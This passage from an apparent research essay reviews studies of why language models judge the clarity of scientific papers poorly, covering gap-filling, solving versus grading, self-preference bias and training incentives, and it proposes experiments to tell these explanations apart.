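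Leniency could also explain why models don't penalise missing steps. *QEDBench* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, found that human graders heavily penalise broken links and unstated constraints, while models tend not to give a zero if the student has written anything mathematically coherent, even if it has no bearing on the problem. A model that gives credit for irrelevant mathematics isn't filling a gap in the argument, so some failures to penalise missing steps probably don't come from background knowledge.

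### Imagining a reader who knows less

Zhang tested whether models can keep their own knowledge out of what a fictional character says. In one scene, the character overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The character doesn't know Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics were saying. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could correct for lucky guesses.

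When 11 open models played characters who couldn't understand what was said around them, the characters revealed it 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When the characters couldn't hear what was said, they revealed it 72 points more often. Yet most of these models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could perceive, so they could identify the limits of a character's knowledge but didn't apply them when writing as that character.

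Five of six proprietary models largely avoided this, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed within about 5 points of the guessing rate in the main tests. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 26 points for speech in an unknown language, though this fell to 3 with more reasoning effort. The best models can therefore respect an explicitly stated boundary, but a reviewer has the harder job of working out what a paper's readers probably don't know.

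Research on exam questions tests a similar skill, predicting what other people will find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with one another than with how hard real students found the questions, and that larger models weren't better. The models could often easily answer questions that people found hard, and telling a model to answer as a weak student didn't reliably change this.

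*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models simulate students of varying ability and used their answers to estimate the difficulty of mathematics questions. The estimates distinguished easy questions from hard ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models weaker at mathematics were often better at simulating struggling students.

An AI reviewer could use a less capable model as a test reader for a paper's method section. *JRE-L* (2025), a system for writing science journalism, has a smaller model read each draft and explain its key terms, on the theory that the model's notes will be better if the draft is accessible. But a small model differs from a newcomer to the field in many ways. For example, it may get stuck on long sentences that any researcher could follow.

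### Missing details in reviews of whole papers

In the perturbation study by Li, Li and colleagues, which also damaged the presentation of papers, GPT-4o removed or obscured essential technical details in the 508 accepted papers. The soundness scores it then gave as a reviewer didn't change significantly. Its presentation scores fell significantly, although the average change rounds to zero. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the model misclassified a flaw in soundness as a flaw in presentation.

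That criticism is debatable. Removing a description from a paper doesn't make the method itself less sound, and NeurIPS treats informing the reader as part of clarity, so it is reasonable to deduct points from the presentation score. The more serious problem is that GPT-4o deducted so little. Still, the presentation scores did fall, which suggests that it didn't fill every gap without noticing.

There is also plenty of evidence that AI reviewers ask for missing details. In tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, several models devoted a larger share of their criticisms to reproducibility than human reviewers did. This seems to contradict the gap-filling hypothesis, since a model that filled in missing details itself wouldn't ask for them.

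But a reviewer can ask for standard items, such as the code, the learning rate or the number of training runs, for almost any machine-learning paper without following it. For the noisy-labels paper, all three requests might be fair, and the authors could satisfy them without stating the selection rule. To ask "How do you get from the scores to the subset?", a reviewer must have followed the method as far as the scores and noticed that the next step is missing.

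Ma and colleagues' results mainly concern this deeper kind of question, because a description could count as ready even without routine settings. Their models' difficulty in finding gaps therefore doesn't contradict the frequent requests for code and settings in AI reviews. Models can also miss standard items, as Litvak's deleted disclosure statement shows.

### Testing the hypothesis on reviewers

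The first premise has only partial support in scientific reviewing. Models can fill some gaps in method descriptions but not others, and none of these studies measured how often they do so while reviewing a paper. The other two premises remain untested in that setting. Ma and colleagues showed that models often fail to find a gap, but did not show that they fail because they mistake their own knowledge for the paper's explanation. None of the studies asked an AI reviewer to predict where a particular kind of reader would get lost in a paper and then compared the prediction with where real readers got lost.

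To test for gap-filling directly, researchers could take a paper that explains its method fully and remove one step that a model can easily supply. In separate sessions, they would ask the model to explain the method, to quote the sentence that states the step, and to review the paper for someone from a neighbouring field. The model would be filling the gap if it included the step in its explanation, falsely claimed that the paper stated it, and didn't mention the omission in its review. If the model instead answered that it could find no such sentence, but still left the omission out of its review, the problem would be what it checks for when reviewing.

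The researchers could then repeat the test, this time leaving out a detail that the model can't infer, such as an arbitrary threshold. If the model misses omissions mainly because it fills in the gaps, it should flag this one more often than the first. If it is just poor at detecting omissions, it should miss both about equally often.

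## Whether the ability to write clearly brings the ability to judge clarity

The gap on clarity seems surprising because of an argument like this:

1. Language models can write clear papers.
2. Anyone who can write clearly can also judge whether someone else has.
3. So language models should be good at judging paper clarity.

Both premises are doubtful. The first treats fluent writing as clear writing, and the second extends to models a generalisation about people.

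### Whether fluent AI writing is clear

Abdulhai and colleagues, who compared human and AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026, also studied how models revise people's essays. They used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the same first drafts, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar.

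The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions. All three models changed it more and in the same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason now counts against its conclusion. A reader who hadn't seen the draft couldn't tell what the student meant.

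The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The models usually received the expert's comments too, and some of these were about content, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. The measure of meaning also shows how much an essay changed, not whether it became harder to follow.

In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied on it heavily than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a strong opinion may have been more inclined to let it write.

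Neither experiment tested whether readers understood the essays, and stronger models may preserve meaning better. The first premise, that models can write clearly, may well be true when a model has a precise account of what it must explain. But fluent prose is weak evidence of clear writing, as the polished version of the noisy-labels passage shows.

### The Generative AI Paradox

The best-known challenge to the second premise comes from West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. They write the hypothesis for a task t as

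g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where g is performance at generating answers, u is performance on a test of understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, if a person and a model are equally good at producing answers, the person will understand such answers considerably better. The hypothesis doesn't require the model to be worse at understanding than at generating, only worse than a person with the same generating ability.

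West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue and summarisation. Each model wrote answers, which crowd workers judged, and also chose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. On one summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

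However, the human figures combine results from different people. The people who had built the datasets wrote the answers, while crowd workers did the choosing, so the experiment didn't show that the same person is good at both.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested models on answering 905 trivia questions and then on judging other models' answers to the same questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and judged 80% of the answers correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 79% and 62%. Only PaLM-2 judged better than it answered, scoring 70% for judging and 66% for answering.

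GPT-4's shortfall came almost entirely from judging the answers of Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. It judged only 64% of those answers correctly, compared with 87% and 88% for the other two models' answers. Those two scores were about the same as its accuracy when answering the questions itself. Even on questions that a model had itself answered correctly, it judged other models' answers with only 80% to 90% accuracy.

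### Newer models as graders

Those models are now far out of date, but the gap between producing and judging persists in some newer ones. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics problems. The models solved the problems and graded solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The flawed solutions left out an essential step, put the steps in random order, argued in a circle, or relied on a premise missing from the problem.

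All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. When they graded solutions, GPT-5 recognised 51.6% of the flawed ones, and Claude Fable 5, the best grader, recognised 83.4%. The models did much better when the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning. They were worst at noticing missing steps, and many also struggled to notice shuffled steps, although the instructions explained that both were flaws.

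These flaws resemble the ones that make a paper unclear. A shuffled solution is badly organised, and one with a missing step explains too little. Sun and colleagues often found in the models' written reasoning that a model had solved the problem itself, checked that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In four open models, they replaced the internal activity produced by a right answer with that produced by a wrong one. The verdict often flipped, so the right answer was part of the cause of the original verdict.

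In one circular solution, a student claimed that a collector had 20 trucks because of an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote. But the student had expressed much the same relation in words, so a lenient human grader might have done the same.

Similarly, an AI reviewer that finds the results of the noisy-labels paper plausible might pay less attention to the methods behind them. Nobody has tested this on whole papers.

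Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of their problems and recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions, so their two abilities were much closer together than the models' were. But the people had an easier set of problems, and they performed near chance on missing steps. The study is better evidence of a gap between models' ability to solve problems and their ability to grade solutions than it is of people's ability to notice omissions.

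Models can also be better at judging answers than at producing them, and a reviewer needs both abilities. In one test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model, both with reasoning switched off, scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging whether a proposed answer was acceptable. When they had to list the acceptable answers themselves, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower.

Producing and judging are related. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that models judged answers significantly better on questions they could answer themselves. Both tasks may draw on the same knowledge, or some questions may simply be easier both to answer and to judge.

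### People with one skill but not the other

One reply to the puzzle is that people can also have one skill without the other. Some excellent editors write little, and some clear writers are too close to a subject to notice what a newcomer wouldn't understand. If people who write clearly can't always judge clarity, it needs no special explanation that models can't either.

The two skills seem more closely linked in people than in language models, though the reply is right that the premise has exceptions. West and colleagues found that people's scores for choosing answers followed their scores for writing them more closely than GPT-4's did, and Sun and colleagues found only a small gap in people. Both results compare averages, so they don't show that the best writers or solvers are also the best judges.

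People who write clearly may also be good at judging clarity because they learn to write by rereading their drafts and fixing what confuses them, which requires judging clarity. A language model can learn to produce clear-looking text by imitating clear text, without ever predicting where a reader will get lost.

CoCoReviewBench offers a rough check on the link in models. GPT-5.2, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B all score about 0.32 above human reviewers on review clarity, but on correctness they differ from the human score by +0.36, +0.01 and −0.25. The three models therefore write equally readable comments that differ greatly in how well they agree with people's. The two scores aren't independent, since the weakest models in the benchmark do badly on both. These scores cover comments on all subjects.

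### Judging which text is better written

A more direct test of the second premise is to show a model two texts and ask which is better written. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five collections of such comparisons into a benchmark of 4,729 pairs. Experts judged four of the collections and members of the public judged the fifth. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each system agreed with the human judges. Guessing would score 50%.

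| System | All pairs | Human text against AI text | Two human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 7.5 | 47.7 |
| o1 | 51.7 | 25.8 | 68.7 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 65.0 | 100.0 | 47.3 |
| Small model trained on expert edits | 74.3 | 99.8 | 67.3 |

The last two columns each come from one of the five collections. GPT-4o scored below chance overall largely because it chose AI text over human text nearly every time. On pairs of human texts, o1 and o3 did as well as the model trained on expert edits. Recognising AI text also raises scores on the benchmark, since Pangram narrowly beat o3 overall without judging quality.

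*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 general-purpose models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and of similar length. The models agreed with the human preference 53.9% of the time on average, and reasoning models did no better than others. One small model trained to reason before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Two others trained that way scored only 57% and 63%, so this training alone doesn't explain the higher score.

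Most of this writing is creative, and a story can be excellent because it leaves things unexplained. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used academic papers and much newer models in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from a high-quality paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6-Sol write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged which version was better. They preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored both versions against criteria generated by GPT-5.6, the AI version won every time.

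The generated criteria mostly listed content that a section should cover, so a section could meet them and still be hard to follow. Sections did better under these criteria if they restated material from the whole paper, and worse if the authors had deliberately left it out.

Li, Jin and colleagues assumed that the human original was better and didn't ask experts to compare the versions, so some of the AI sections may have been clearer. *LitReview Arena* (2026) did ask experts, and they ranked human-written literature reviews first. But a Qwen model used as a judge gave those reviews an Elo rating of 310, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. (Elo ratings are also used in chess, and a higher rating means more wins.) The judge agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the literature, with a correlation of 0.55, but had trouble judging its structure.

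Other evidence is more favourable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs, and the experts judged overall quality rather than clarity. But since every report was AI-written, a general preference for AI text can't explain the agreement.

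### Preference for machine-written text

Several of these results suggest that models favour text like their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a model that preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature, and praised its own for "conciseness and clarity". *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that models recognise and favour their own output, and later work that links this preference to how familiar a text is to the model. A model might therefore also favour text from other models, or human prose that resembles model output.

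People can have a similar preference. The crowd workers in West and colleagues' study often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant or more informative. The experts in the writing benchmarks were much less impressed by AI text, so an AI reviewer should be compared with experienced readers.

This preference probably explains little of the gap in CoCoReviewBench. About two-thirds of its papers are from conferences with submission deadlines before ChatGPT's release, so hardly any of those papers can contain text from a modern chatbot. A bias against human prose should also make AI reviewers criticize the writing more often than human reviewers do, but most of the evidence shows that they criticize it less often. The preference could matter more for recent papers, if AI reviewers overlook gaps in model-polished prose.

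### What training rewards

Another explanation is that developers train models mainly on tasks with checkable answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A program can check a number or run code, but it can't easily check whether a newcomer to a field would follow a paper. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that writing "lacks verifiable rewards". Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that the current emphasis on such rewards may even make models communicate worse, but they didn't test this.

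Sun and colleagues blame the same kind of training for the grading failures, because it rewards a right answer however the model reached it. Their results complicate this explanation, since models trained specifically to check reasoning step by step missed similar flaws. Rewarding attention to individual steps was evidently not enough, at least in the form those models' developers used.

The writing benchmarks give the explanation mixed support. A small model trained on expert edits outscored o3, which suggests that suitable examples matter more than general ability. But o3, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o, which isn't one. Training on checkable answers may have helped o3 judge prose, but its higher score could also come from other improvements between the two models.

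### Asking about one subject at a time

Models may also be able to judge clarity but seldom do so because nobody asks them to. A general request for a review doesn't specify what to assess, so the model may focus on experiments and proofs.

Deng and colleagues built ReviewAgent, a system that makes the request specific. They split human reviews of 34,000 other papers by subcategory and trained a model on the resulting 321,000 sets of comments. For each new paper, ReviewAgent makes 22 separate calls, one for every subcategory except figures, and joins the comments into one review. They also trained a simpler system, ReviewMerge, to write a comprehensive review in a single pass. The table shows how each system's score differs from the human score.

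| | ReviewAgent | ReviewMerge | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.30 | −0.08 | +0.36 |
| Thoroughness | +1.09 | +0.39 | +0.64 |
| Grounding | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.92 |
| Verifiability | +0.96 | +0.12 | +0.78 |
| Review clarity | −0.35 | +0.31 | +0.32 |

ReviewAgent is nearly as correct as GPT-5.2 and more thorough, but its comments are less readable than human reviewers' comments. A system can evidently write unclear comments that still agree well with people's. However, these scores are averages over all subjects, and Deng and colleagues don't report ReviewAgent's scores for clarity comments alone. Its comments on paper clarity might have improved less than the rest, or not at all.

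The improvement over ReviewMerge also has several possible causes. ReviewAgent writes more, which helps with thoroughness in particular. The researchers also removed many duplicate and mistaken opinions from its training data. Finally, training on human comments may have taught it new abilities rather than revealed ones the original model already had.

Li, Jin and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they changed the judge's criteria without retraining the judge. Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's model, wrote the AI sections and was the judge throughout. Another model repeatedly revised the instructions for generating the criteria so that human-written sections would score higher than the AI ones. On five papers held back from this process, the human sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the AI sections' fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

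The revised criteria rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose, all of which can make a paper clearer. This suggests that the judge could apply better standards than it used by default. But the revisions were meant to make the human sections win, so the criteria may partly have rewarded signs of human authorship. The researchers told the revising model to avoid superficial signs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

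More explicit instructions don't always help much. GPT-4o's score on the writing benchmark rose from 40.9% to 54.3% when Chakrabarty and colleagues showed it five examples, but further examples did not raise it further. In Sun and colleagues' study, models missed flaws that the instructions specifically described.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when researchers plant a fault in a paper, such as the missing selection rule or an assumption stated too late.

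| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours text like its own | It misses the fault more often in prose by a similar model than in human prose | Plant the same fault in human-written and AI-written versions with the same content |
| Training neglects judgments of exposition | Asking directly about clarity helps little, but training on readers' difficulties helps a lot | Train one copy of a model on where real readers got lost and another, for equally long, on mathematics |
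| The model can judge clarity but isn't asked to | It finds the fault when asked directly about clarity but omits it from a general review | Give the same untrained model both requests, with the same limit on length |

Researchers would also have to rule out the other proposed causes. They could give the model formatted pages instead of extracted text, keep the wording equally confident in every version, and include some gaps that the model can't fill from background knowledge.

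The experiment with two requests should come first because it takes few resources and needs no new training. It should include papers without planted faults, since a model asked to find unclear passages may report some even when there are none. If the direct request increased false complaints as much as it increased faults found, it would only have made the model more likely to criticise.

A model that finds planted faults may still be unable to predict where real readers get confused. To test whether it can, researchers would also need records of where people got confused in real papers.
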